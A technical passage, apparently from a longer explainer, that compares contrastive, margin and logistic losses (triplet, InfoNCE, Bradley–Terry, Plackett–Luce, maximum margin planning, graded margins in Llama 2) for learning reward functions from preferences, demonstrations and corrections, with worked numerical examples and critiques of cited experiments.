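max(0, m − Δ) = max(0, d(x, y⁺) − d(x, y⁻) + m)

The left side is the pairwise hinge loss and the right side is the triplet loss. If the preferred response is at distance 0.5 and the dispreferred one is at 0.6, the gap is 0.1, so with a margin of 0.2 both losses are 0.1.

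The pair loss has no equivalent of this kind, because it treats each distance separately. Suppose that somebody used it anyway, counting preferred responses as matches for the prompt and dispreferred ones as non-matches. A response that wins a share w of its comparisons would have the average loss

½w d² + ½(1 − w)(m − d)²

for distances up to m. If the distance can vary freely, the minimum is at d = (1 − w)m. The distance would then record how often the response lost, but not to what. A response that wins half its comparisons against excellent rivals would end up as far from the prompt as one that wins half against poor rivals. The hinge and Bradley–Terry losses avoid this because the gap includes the rival's score.

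InfoNCE with one negative is the Bradley–Terry loss when the reward r is the similarity score s divided by the temperature τ. Its softmax is then e^(r⁺) / (e^(r⁺) + e^(r⁻)), the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred response wins.

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's reward function with this loss and a temperature of 2. They call it conceptually similar to the loss of Hadsell and colleagues, since both concentrate on pairs the model has not yet separated. However, the loss has the same form as InfoNCE with a single negative.

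For several negatives, the matching preference model is Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It fills first place from all n items, with probabilities proportional to e^r, then fills second place from the items that remain, and so on:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ yₙ) = e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + … + e^(rₙ)) × e^(r₂)/(e^(r₂) + … + e^(rₙ)) × …

The probability that y₁ ranks first is the sum of the probabilities of every ranking that starts with y₁. These probabilities all share the same first factor. The other factors form a Plackett–Luce model of the remaining items, so their products sum to one over all possible orders. The probability that y₁ ranks first is therefore just the first factor, which is the InfoNCE softmax. This makes InfoNCE minus the logarithm of the probability that the preferred item ranks first.

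For example, we can add two responses to the earlier pair, so that A scores 1.2, B 0.7, C 0.2 and D −0.8. The annotator prefers A, and the other three are the negatives.

| Response | Score | e^score | Chance of first place | Chance that A wins a pair against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 3.320 | 0.474 | – |
| B | 0.7 | 2.014 | 0.287 | 0.622 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.221 | 0.174 | 0.731 |
| D | −0.8 | 0.449 | 0.064 | 0.881 |

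The InfoNCE loss is −log 0.474 = 0.747. The Bradley–Terry losses for A against each of its three rivals add up to 0.914, which corresponds to a probability of 0.401. The sum is larger because it treats the three comparisons as independent, whereas in a single ranking, if A finishes above B, it probably finishes above C too. The loss for the complete order A, B, C, D is 1.664, and more than half of it comes from ordering B, C and D.

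The slope of the InfoNCE loss with respect to a negative's score equals that response's chance of first place, so B receives 55% of the downward push, C 33% and D 12%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.25 raises B's share to 88%. InfoNCE therefore concentrates on high-scoring negatives without anyone having to select them, and the temperature controls how strongly it does so.

One formula covers all these cases. If Δᵢ is the preferred item's lead over negative i before any division by the temperature, the loss is

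τ log(1 + Σᵢ exp((m − Δᵢ)/τ))

When m = 0, this formula is InfoNCE multiplied by τ. When there is only one negative, it is the softened hinge with κ = 1/τ. As τ approaches zero, only the smallest gap matters, and the formula becomes the triplet loss on the closest negative.

### Unrelated items and worse items

The formulas match, but the losses use different kinds of negative examples. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) describes InfoNCE as distinguishing samples that occur together from samples that do not. Its negatives are drawn at random from other data and are unrelated to the anchor. In a preference pair, both responses answer the same prompt, and the dispreferred one may be a good answer that somebody liked slightly less.

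van den Oord and colleagues derived what InfoNCE learns from random negatives. Up to a constant for each anchor, the best possible score is

log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

where p(y | x) is the probability of y alongside x and p(y) is its probability overall. The result holds for any number of negatives. This score measures association. Suppose that a developer trained a reward function on good answers as positives and answers to other prompts as negatives. It would learn which answers are on topic, and a wrong answer to the right question would score well. If the negatives are dispreferred answers to the same prompt, the same derivation puts the distribution of dispreferred answers in the denominator. The score then measures how much more common an answer is among the preferred ones.

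A speech experiment by van den Oord and colleagues shows how much the choice of negatives can matter. They trained a network on 100 hours of recordings, then tested whether a simple classifier could use its embeddings to identify which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came from several speakers and included other moments of the same recording. It fell to 57.3% when the negatives came only from other recordings by several speakers, but stayed at 64.6% when those other recordings were by the same speaker. This is probably because a network can find the positive by voice alone if most negatives have a different voice, and so learns less about the sounds. A reward function could take a similar shortcut if its dispreferred responses all differ from the preferred ones in something easy to detect, such as length.

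Contrastive learning and reward learning also differ in what is kept after training. After contrastive training, engineers usually discard the score and use the embedding, in which two items can be equally far from the anchor and still far from each other. Reward learning keeps the score, which is a single number, so a story and a poem with the same score may have nothing else in common. Some robotics methods, however, use contrastive similarity as the reward by comparing a camera image with a written description of the goal. Krack and colleagues object that looking similar does not always mean making progress.

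Krack and colleagues' own reward function takes two camera images and a written goal, and learns from pairs of states whose true rewards a simulator has calculated. It ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when the normalised rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7. Accuracy fell at larger differences, which they attribute to nearly identical images having very different rewards, as when an object slips from the gripper. A loss that compares rewards doesn't help if the embedding has lost the detail that the reward depends on.

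The labels also differ. Whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on the third photograph in the triplet, but a response's label depends on what it is compared with, so response B can be dispreferred to A and preferred to C. The hinge can satisfy both preferences by placing B at least m below A and at least m above C, but these margins add up along the ranking, which doesn't happen when matching faces. With FaceNet's squared distances, which cannot exceed 4, at most 21 responses to one prompt could be ranked with a margin of 0.2 between neighbours.

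### Hard negatives and wrong labels

Most triplets drawn at random already satisfy the margin, so the hinge has zero slope on them and they contribute nothing to training. Schroff and colleagues therefore searched batches of about 1,800 photographs for hard negatives, which are photographs of other people that lie close to the anchor. They didn't search the whole dataset because that was impractical and they expected mislabelled and badly taken photographs to dominate the results.

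Choosing the closest negative can make training more vulnerable to labelling errors. Suppose 1,000 photographs carry other people's names, but 10 of them actually show the person in the anchor. A randomly chosen negative is wrong 1% of the time. The closest negative is nearly always one of the 10, because a working network places photographs of the same person close together. As the network improves, the closest negative is more reliably a mislabelled photograph, and training then pushes true matches apart.

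Choosing the hardest negatives can also make the network collapse, so that every face has the same embedding. If the positive is at distance 0.9, the hardest negative is at 0.3 and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.8. Identical embeddings would make both distances zero and reduce the loss to 0.2. Schroff and colleagues avoided this by choosing semi-hard negatives, which are further away than the positive but still within the margin. With the positive at 0.5 and the negative at 0.6, the loss is 0.1, and collapse would raise it to 0.2. A reward function has the same weakness if training uses only pairs it currently misorders, since giving every response the same score would lower the hinge loss on every such pair.

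In preference learning, a hard negative is a rejected response that scores nearly as high as the preferred one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators disagree most about responses with similar scores, so choosing hard pairs means choosing pairs with less reliable labels, even if every annotator is careful.

### Hard Preference Sampling

In *HPS* (Hard Preference Sampling), Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) use hard negatives to train a language model directly, with an implicit reward as the score. HPS keeps only the first factor of the Plackett–Luce loss, which compares the preferred response with all the others but does not compare the others with each other. The later factors would train the model to rank a harmful response above a more harmful one, which Zou and colleagues consider bad for safety.

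HPS then samples one dispreferred response for each prompt instead of processing them all. The chance of choosing response y is proportional to

e^(γ · r_est(x, y))

where r_est is the score from a separate, existing reward model and γ controls the preference for hard examples. If the estimated scores of B, C and D are those in the table, γ = 1 gives B a 55% chance of selection and γ = 5 gives it 92%. A negative γ favours easy examples, and at γ = −5 the weakest response, D, has a 99% chance. The team raised γ from −5 to 5 in steps, so training began with easy negatives and moved to hard ones later.

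The sampled response stands in for all N dispreferred responses, so its term in the softmax is multiplied by N. The loss becomes

log(1 + N e^(−Δ)) = log(1 + e^(−(Δ − log N)))

which is a Bradley–Terry loss with a built-in margin of log N. With 99 dispreferred responses that margin is 4.6.

Zou and colleagues prove that, if scores are bounded, then as γ and N grow without limit, the loss is lowest when the gap between the preferred response and its highest-scoring alternative is as large as possible. This is a maximum margin for each prompt. They also prove an upper bound on the estimation error that grows with the number of responses, while their bound for the full Plackett–Luce loss grows with the square of that number. This doesn't establish that the actual error is lower, because both results are only upper bounds.

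The team generated 100 responses to each prompt and fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table compares three losses that use the implicit reward of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward function. The Bradley–Terry version compared each prompt's best response with its worst. The gaps are differences in log-probability relative to the reference model. Both the gaps and the reward scores are from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The human ratings are out of five and come from 20 raters, who judged responses to 30 prompts from two datasets.

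| Loss | Training hours | Average gap | Reward score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Plackett–Luce | 168.4 | −0.795 | 0.430 | 3.69 |
| Bradley–Terry, best against worst | 62.8 | 0.349 | 0.431 | 3.82 |
| HPS | 64.4 | 2.723 | 0.430 | 3.93 |

HPS takes far less time than the full ranking loss and only slightly longer than the pairwise one. Its average gap is nearly eight times that of the Bradley–Terry version, and the team interprets a larger gap as less harmful output. But the loss is designed to increase this gap, and the reward score, which comes from a different reward model than the one used in training, did not change. Better support comes from a language model judge, which rated HPS better than the Bradley–Terry version in 58.7% of cases on the same data and worse in 13.6%, with ties in the rest. Human ratings also favor HPS, but by only 0.11 points.

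The large gap also depends on β, the multiplier that turns log-probabilities into implicit rewards. A higher β keeps the trained model closer to the reference. At β = 0.1, the setting in the table, the HPS model had moved further from the reference than the Bradley–Terry model (a divergence of 11.8 against 8.5). At β = 0.25, the gaps were −0.146 for HPS and −0.206 for Bradley–Terry, and at β = 1 HPS was slightly behind. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, both gaps were strongly negative even at β = 0.1 (−5.359 for HPS and −5.441 for Bradley–Terry).

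Larger pools of responses helped HPS more than Bradley–Terry. With five responses per prompt, the gaps were 0.600 and 0.166. A larger pool contains harder negatives, but it also raises the built-in margin, from log 4 ≈ 1.4 with five responses to 4.6 with 100. This comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

The experiments varied the number of responses and β, but not the share of wrong labels, which are the known danger of hard negatives. In a pool of 100 answers, several may be as good as the preferred one, and HPS is most likely to sample those and train the model against them. For prompts with two valid answers, Zou and colleagues propose adding a second loss that treats the other valid answer as preferred. In their formula, however, the first loss still counts that answer as dispreferred, so the two losses partly conflict.

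### Learning features first, then preferences

A contrastive loss can also be used first to learn features of a robot's behaviour, followed by a preference loss to learn what a person wants from the robot. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) did this in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* with a small wheeled robot that helps people find objects in a room. They asked 25 participants to design the signals the robot uses to show its state, such as "searching" or "has the item". Each signal combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement, chosen from a database of more than 8,000 options.

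The participants could browse up to 100 options at a time and try any of them on the robot. Dennler and colleagues recorded which ones they tried and which they ignored. Each participant tried about 73 options on average, at about nine seconds each, whereas a direct question about their favourite of three options took 27 seconds. The data was therefore quick to collect, and participants produced it while doing something they wanted to do anyway.

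Each triplet contains two behaviours from one group (explored or ignored) and one from the other. The triplet loss brings the first two closer together than either is to the third. Since the first two are interchangeable, the team applied the loss twice, with each as the anchor in turn. Swapping the two items in a preference pair, however, reverses the judgement. The triplets also don't record which behaviours are better. Participants tried some options only to find out what the robot could do, so "explored" means that a behaviour caught their attention.

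The second stage added preferences from another 42 people, who each ranked five behaviours at a time, in ten rounds. Dennler and colleagues kept the learned features fixed and trained a reward function for each person with the Bradley–Terry loss on every pair in each ranking, which treats overlapping comparisons as independent. The table shows how often the reward function predicted held-out choices. In the first column, the features came from the triplet loss combined with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. In the second, a network learned each person's reward from the raw data.

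| Type of signal | Triplet and autoencoder features | Reward learned from raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 97.3% | 93.8% |
| Sound | 94.0% | 90.2% |
| Head movement | 97.1% | 56.9% |

Ten rankings are too few to learn head movements from raw data, and features from other people's exploration make up for the shortage. But the triplet loss was not essential to that result. For head movements, a randomly initialised network also gave some of the best features, and the feature-learning methods did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. For video and sound, the combined features significantly outperformed those from methods that used no exploration data.

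A second test measured how quickly a linear reward function came to match a person's favourite, for five sizes of embedding and three types of signal. Features learned with the triplet loss were best in 13 of the 15 cases, once with the triplet loss alone and 12 times when it was combined with a loss that reconstructs the behaviour. But reconstruction can also make the features worse. It places the gestures for fear and excitement close together because their joint angles are very similar, although people read them as opposites.

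The team tried seven margins for the triplet loss, from 0.01 to 10. A margin of 0.1 worked best for video and sound, while 2 worked best for head movements. Unlike FaceNet's, these embeddings had no fixed length, so the twentyfold difference may only reflect how widely each network spread its features.

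## Learning rewards from demonstrations and corrections

When a person drives a robot along a path, a learning algorithm can turn the demonstration into comparisons by assuming that the person preferred this path to every other path the robot could have taken. A correction, such as pushing a robot arm back on course, adds a comparison between what the person wanted and what the robot was doing. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from behaviour.

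The order of the paths alone gives too little information to learn a reward. If the demonstrated path only has to score at least as well as the alternatives, a reward of zero everywhere meets the requirement. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) explain in *Maximum Margin Planning* that the standard problem is ill-posed for this reason, since every policy is optimal under a zero reward. Requiring a strictly higher score excludes the zero reward but still allows rewards that put the demonstration ahead by almost nothing.

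In the example used for the methods that follow, a robot has to cross a park on a map of square cells, and the demonstrator keeps to the road. The features of a path are how many road cells and how many grass cells it contains.

| Path | Road cells | Grass cells | Cells off the demonstrated path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Near miss | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If every cell costs 1, so that w = (−1, −1), the scores are −6, −6 and −4, and the robot takes the shortcut.

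### Abbeel and Ng's common margin

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by its feature expectations μ, the totals of each feature that it collects on average, with later steps counting for less. With a linear reward, the value of a policy is w · μ. Their method starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps:

1. Among weights with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, find those that give the largest t for which w · μ(expert) ≥ w · μ(πⱼ) + t holds for every policy πⱼ found so far.
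2. If t is below a small tolerance ε, stop. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, and add it to the list.

The first step is a support vector machine that separates the expert from the robot's policies. A reward of zero everywhere gives a margin of t = 0, so any weights that score the expert above all of those policies give a larger margin.

Suppose the robot's first policy takes the shortcut. The difference in features is (6, −4), so the best weights point in that direction, at (0.83, −0.55). The margin t is the length of the difference, 7.2. The demonstration scores highest of the three paths under these weights, so the next policy follows it, t falls to zero and the method stops. A shrinking margin indicates success here because no linear reward function of limited size then scores the expert far above all the robot's policies. That includes the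 expert's true reward function, if it is linear in these features, so at least one of the policies comes within ε of the expert's performance.

The guarantee covers performance but not whether the weights are right. One of the two researchers demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each, and the method imitated all of them. For a "nice" driver, it learned a weight of −0.077 for collisions and 0.032 for the right lane. The middle and left lanes got nearly equal weights, 0.0078 and 0.0077, although this driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left. Abbeel and Ng chose the final policies by inspection after 30 rounds of training for each style.

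### Maximum margin planning

Abbeel and Ng use the same margin t for every alternative. In maximum margin planning, the margin depends on how far the alternative departs from the demonstration:

w · μ(demo) ≥ w · μ(alternative) + L(demo, alternative) − slack

Here μ sums the features along a path, and L can be the number of cells on the alternative that the demonstrator did not visit. The near miss must therefore score at least 1 below the demonstration, and the shortcut must score at least 4 below it. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing L so that nearby paths count as partly correct. A designer can also use L to encode prior knowledge, by marking certain places as bad choices so that any path through them must lose by a large margin.

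Training minimises the average slack plus (λ/2)‖w‖². For each demonstration, the slack is the hinge loss on the worst alternative:

max over all paths of [w · μ(path) + L(demo, path)] − w · μ(demo)

The slack cannot be negative, because the demonstration is one of the paths. In the example, a reward of zero everywhere now has a slack of 4, because the shortcut's total reward is not below the demonstration's by the required margin.

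A map has far too many paths to check one by one. But L is a sum over cells, so the algorithm can add 1 to the reward of every cell off the demonstrated path and run an ordinary route planner. The planner returns the path with the highest w · μ + L, which is the worst violator. The learning step then compares its features with those of the demonstration:

w ← w − α[μ(worst violator) − μ(demo) + λw]

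where α is the step size. The bracket is a subgradient, which replaces the gradient where the maximum switches from one path to another and the loss has a corner.

At w = (−1, −1), the near miss scores −6 + 1 = −5 with L added, and the shortcut −4 + 4 = 0. The shortcut is the worst violator, with a slack of 0 − (−6) = 6. Leaving out the small λ term and taking α = 0.1, the update is

w = (−1, −1) + 0.1 × [(6, 0) − (0, 4)] = (−0.4, −1.4)

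Road has become cheaper and grass more expensive. The table also shows a second update, with α = 0.05.

| Alternative | Margin L | Gap at the start | Gap after one update | Gap after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Shortcut | 4 | −2 | 3.2 | 5.8 |

After one update, the robot already prefers the demonstrated path. The near miss has a gap of 1.0, which meets its margin. The shortcut has a gap of 3.2, which is still 0.8 short of its margin, so the second update is against the shortcut again. If both alternatives had a margin of 4, the near miss would be 3 short and the second update would be against it instead, even though taking that path would be a much smaller mistake than taking the shortcut.

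Because the margin depends on L, lowering the slack also lowers an upper limit on the number of wrong cells in the robot's path. The path the robot would choose under w scores at least as high as the demonstration, so the slack is at least L for that path. At the start, for example, the robot would take the shortcut, where L is 4, and the slack is 6. When demonstrations arrive one after another and some w meets every margin, Ratliff and colleagues bound the total loss over n rounds by ‖w‖√(n(1 + log n)), so the average loss per round tends to zero. They note that using the same margin for all wrong paths would give a much weaker bound that grows with the size of the map.

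The weights must also have the right sign. The shortest weight vector that meets both margins in the example is (0.5, −0.5), which rewards the robot for every road cell. On a map with more than three paths, the robot could then earn more reward by driving in circles. Ratliff and colleagues avoid this by keeping costs positive, for instance by setting any weight with the wrong sign to zero after each update.

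In their first experiment, the features came from the colours in a satellite image. After one demonstrated path along a road, the planner followed roads in a different part of the map, and after one path through trees, it stayed hidden. In a second experiment, which used laser readings from a helicopter, the team also trained a classifier to predict the demonstrator's next move. The classifier was right 70–85% of the time but produced poor paths. Costs learned from hand-labelled regions looked plausible on the map but led to significantly worse routes than maximum margin planning. These comparisons support learning through a planner, but they don't isolate the effect of the margin, because no version of the method had a fixed one. A follow-up, *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006), kept the loss-scaled margin and extended the method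 with boosting, which builds a model in stages.

### One hinge loss for several kinds of correction

Demonstrating a whole task can be difficult, particularly with a robot arm that has many joints. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, let the teacher interrupt the robot instead and give whichever feedback is easiest. Their algorithm converts the feedback into a loss L(a) for every action a that the robot could have taken. It then trains a linear score with a generalised hinge loss:

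max over all actions of [L(a) + w · φ(a)] − w · φ(â)

where φ(a) lists the features of an action and â is the action with the lowest L. This has the same form as the slack in maximum margin planning, with single actions in place of paths. The published formula has the two scores the other way round, which suits weights that measure cost. If the teacher says nothing, the robot's action was good enough and the weights stay the same.

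The test robot was a small simulated car that followed set routes through three houses. At each step it chose among 64 short trajectories, so checking them all was enough to find the one that most violated the margin. The three kinds of feedback lead to different margins.

| Feedback | Loss L(a) |
|---|---|
| Action: the teacher picks one of the 64 | 0 for that action, 100 for the rest |
| Preference: the teacher chooses between the robot's action and a random one | Distance from a to the preferred action minus distance from a to the rejected one, measured in features |
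| Semantic: the teacher gives rough advice such as "avoid doors" | 0 if a follows the advice better than the robot's action did, otherwise 100, added up over doors, stairs, chairs and the route |

Action feedback has a fixed margin, so a trajectory almost identical to the one the teacher chose must score lower by as much as a terrible one. Preference feedback has a variable margin, equal to the difference between the two actions' losses. With a single feature, suppose the preferred action has the value 3, the rejected action 1 and some third action 2.5. Their losses are −2, 2 and −1, so the preferred action must lead the rejected one by 4 and the third by 1. The teacher never saw the third action, so its margin depends on the assumption that people like actions with features similar to those of the one they chose.

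Schmittle and colleagues prove that the robot can learn from a teacher's imperfect suggestions, as long as each one achieves at least a fraction α of the improvement that the best action would bring. The robot's total excess loss over T rounds then grows no faster than √T/α, so the average per round falls towards zero. The proof also assumes that some w keeps the hinge loss small over the whole run, which is more likely when the teacher is consistent.

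In the experiments, simulated teachers corrected the robot whenever its loss under their hidden preferences exceeded 1. On the door-avoidance task, all three kinds of feedback brought the loss close to zero within 5,000 steps. The team reports that the loss levelled off at around 20 on the other two tasks, and attributes this to the teachers stopping their corrections too early. That explanation is hard to reconcile with teachers who correct any loss above 1. Action feedback consistently needed the fewest corrections, while the ranking of preference and semantic feedback varied by task.

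The robot still did the door task well when random noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added to the teacher's judgements, but at 2 it ignored the doors and just followed the route. In another test, stricter teachers got behaviour closer to what they wanted but had to give more corrections. Real teachers may be less consistent than these programs. The semantic feedback was calculated from the features of the teacher's preferred action, so the experiments did not test whether a robot could learn from spoken advice.

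### Logistic losses for demonstrations and corrections

Demonstrators make mistakes, which maximum margin planning handles with slack. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) instead treats demonstrations as noisy choices and gives every path a probability. In the common form of this model, the probability is proportional to e^(w · μ(path)), and the loss is the negative log probability of the demonstration. This is the softmax loss of contrastive learning, with every possible path as an alternative.

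At the initial weights in the example, the demonstration and the near miss each have a probability of 0.11, and the shortcut has 0.79. The maximum entropy gradient step compares the demonstration's features with the average over all three paths, weighted by these probabilities, and moves w in the direction (4.8, −3.3). Maximum margin planning used only the worst violator and moved w in the direction (6, −4). The formula that connects InfoNCE to the triplet loss also connects these two methods, with L(demo, path) as the margin for each path. It gives the maximum entropy loss when τ = 1 and L = 0, and approaches the maximum margin slack as the temperature τ approaches zero with L in place. With L in place and τ above zero, the loss is smooth and still requires larger gaps for worse paths.

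Summing probabilities over all trajectories takes a lot of computation when the reward function is a neural network and the robot has many joints. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) instead make a few copies of a demonstration with smooth random deformations and use the Bradley–Terry loss to train the network to score the original above each copy. For a correction, they train the network to score it above its deformed copies and above the segment of the robot's motion that the person replaced. For preferences, they use only the pairs that the person ranked, because the preferred trajectory may still be worse than its deformed copies.

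This method has no L, so its loss doesn't depend on how far a copy deviates from the original. If a copy that deviates by a millimetre and one that deviates by ten centimetres both score 0.5 below the original, both have a loss of 0.47. The millimetre copy may be just as good as the original, since nobody guides an arm that precisely, but the loss still pushes its score down. The method also uses random deformations as alternatives, which need no planner during reward training but stay close to the human's trajectory. Training may therefore never include a distant trajectory with a wrongly high score, which the search for the worst violator is designed to find.

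Mehta and Losey tested the method on a simulated robot arm that carried a cup of coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Simulated humans gave six pieces of feedback. With two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences, the arm's final trajectory was significantly better than with six pieces of one kind or an even split between two kinds. It was about as good as the trajectory from a method that knew the relevant features in advance. The results favour combining kinds of feedback, but they don't show whether the logistic loss was better than a margin loss, because none of the four competing methods in this test used a margin loss.

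### What robotics uses now

Recent robotics work mostly uses logistic losses. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes many current inverse reinforcement learning methods as based on maximum entropy, and *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) trains its reward functions this way. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods built on large pretrained models. It lists Bradley–Terry as the common choice for learning scores from preferences, and Plackett–Luce for ranked lists. Other methods in the survey use regression, contrastive losses or ranking losses, some of which may include margins.

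Researchers still have to decide what a demonstration should outscore. Liang and colleagues describe reward models that learn from successful videos played backwards or cut short. Each edit teaches the model a different distinction, which may not match a real failure. For example, a reversed video shows an object rising back into the gripper, while a real dropped object falls. They also warn that a model trained on artificially disturbed behaviour may learn to recognise the disturbance instead of the failure. A network trained on randomly deformed trajectories could similarly learn to penalise the shape of the deformations. Recordings of real failures avoid this problem, but large robot datasets consist mostly of successes.

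## Turning strength labels into fixed margins

The plain Bradley–Terry loss does not use the annotator's grade, so a "slightly better" pair and a "significantly better" pair have the same loss at the same gap. Researchers usually include the grade by subtracting a margin from the gap, multiplying the loss by a weight, or replacing the certain label with a probability. All three methods require someone to choose a number for each grade before training starts.

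### The three losses

With m for the margin, k for the weight and q for the probability, the losses on a pair are:

margin loss: −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss: −k log σ(Δ)

soft-label loss: −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ)

The margin loss comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of language models. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss for the HelpSteer2 data. Afsharrad and colleagues credit the soft-label loss to a 2024 report on Apple's models, and the probabilities in the table are their example values.

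| Grade | Margin m | Weight k | Soft label q | Gap with the lowest soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | – | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The weights have no entry for "negligibly better" because HelpSteer2 had only three grades.

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.7, a gap of 0.5, and the annotator calls A significantly better. The next table gives the loss at that gap and its slope at four gaps. A negative slope means training increases the gap.

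| Loss | Loss at Δ = 0.5 | Slope at −3 | Slope at 0.5 | Slope at 2.94 | Slope at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.47 | −0.95 | −0.38 | −0.05 | −0.007 |
| Margin of 3 | 2.58 | −1.00 | −0.92 | −0.51 | −0.12 |
| Scaled by 3 | 1.42 | −2.86 | −1.13 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.90 | −0.33 | 0 | +0.04 |

The soft-label loss stops pushing at Δ = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and pulls larger gaps back. Since log(1 + e^Δ) = Δ + log(1 + e^(−Δ)), the formula simplifies to

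−log σ(Δ) + (1 − q)Δ

This loss is the plain loss plus 0.05 times the gap. The gap stops growing when the slope of the plain loss shrinks to 0.05.

The margin and scaled losses have a negative slope everywhere, so they push the gap of a lone pair up without limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the fading gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss as hard-example mining, because confident pairs come to contribute little to training. A margin delays this fading. At a gap of 3, equal to the margin, the margin loss still has half of its maximum slope, while a hinge loss with the same margin would reach zero.

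### Margins and weights compared

When the gap Δ is large, the plain loss is close to e^(−Δ), and subtracting a margin m from the gap multiplies this by e^m. A margin of 3 therefore multiplies the loss by e³, or about 20, while multiplying the loss by 3 is equivalent to a margin of only log 3, or about 1.1. When the model has the pair badly wrong, the slope of the loss is already close to −1, so a margin hardly changes it, but multiplying the loss by 3 triples it. A margin therefore increases the influence of strong pairs that the model already orders correctly, and a weight also increases the influence of those it gets wrong.

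Authors sometimes use the same name for a loss that subtracts a margin from the reward gap and a loss that is multiplied by a weight. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that the developers of INF-ORM, a 2024 reward model, had GPT-4o grade each pair and assigned values of 10, 3 and 1. The paper builds a similar baseline and calls it "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin", but its formula multiplies the loss by these values. Subtracting 10 from the reward gap instead would give the strongest pairs about 22,000 times the weight of the plain loss at large gaps, rather than ten times.

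Very long training removes much of the effect of either number. In the earlier example with a linear score, two pairs had the difference vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1). If the first pair now has a margin of 3 and the second a margin of 1, a hinge loss with a small penalty on the length of the weights requires 2w₁ ≥ 3 and w₂ ≥ 1. The solution moves from (0.5, 1) to (1.5, 1), so the grades have changed the direction of the weights and therefore how the model ranks new responses.

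Adding margins to the exponential loss from that example turns it into e^(−(Δ−m)), and the gaps at time 1,000,000 become 18.2 and 14.8, compared with 15.2 and 13.8 without margins. Each gap is larger by the size of its margin, but both keep growing as training continues, so the direction still tends to (0.5, 1). Multiplying the losses by 3 and 1 instead leads to the same limit. Reward-model training usually stops long before this point. Both Meta's team and Wang and colleagues trained their graded losses for a single pass over the data, because longer training led to overfitting. In such a short run, margins and weights still affect which pairs the model learns most from.

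### What happens to the probabilities

With a margin, the best gap is no longer the log-odds of the preference, as it is under the plain loss. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer A, 30% prefer B, and everyone gives the same grade, with m = 1. The average loss is

0.7 × log(1 + e^(1−Δ)) + 0.3 × log(1 + e^(1+Δ))

Under the plain loss, the majority's and minority's pulls balance at the log-odds gap of 0.85, where each is 0.21. The margin raises the majority's pull to 0.38 but the minority's to only 0.26, because the minority's slope was already closer to its maximum. The gap therefore grows to 1.43, where σ(Δ) is 81%.

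The table shows σ(Δ) at the best gap for three majorities, again with the same grade from everyone.

| Share preferring A | Plain or scaled | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 | Soft label of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 83% | 54.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 81% | 96% | 68% |
| 95% | 95% | 98% | 99.7% | 90.5% |

A margin of 3 overstates the strength of a narrow majority. The soft label errs by less, but it understates that strength because it already allows for doubt about each verdict, and real disagreement in the data adds to that doubt. Disagreement is common. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that human graders' preferences differed on about 20–30% of Apple's preference data, usually for subjective, difficult or obscure prompts.

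The two camps can also differ in how strong their preferences are. Suppose seven annotators call A slightly better and three call B significantly better. With the values in the first table, the margin loss has its minimum at a gap of 1.31 in favour of A. The soft-label loss also favours A, but only by 0.16. The scaled loss gives the majority a total weight of 7 × 1 = 7 and the minority 3 × 3 = 9, so it favours B by 0.25. Choosing a loss therefore involves a value judgement about whether a few strong opinions should outweigh many mild ones.

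As with the hinge loss, these distortions matter mainly when a policy has to weigh reward against other goals.

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, graded "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The team tested two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model, a large set of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a small set a third of that size. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that the model ordered correctly, using figures from *Llama 2*.

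| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

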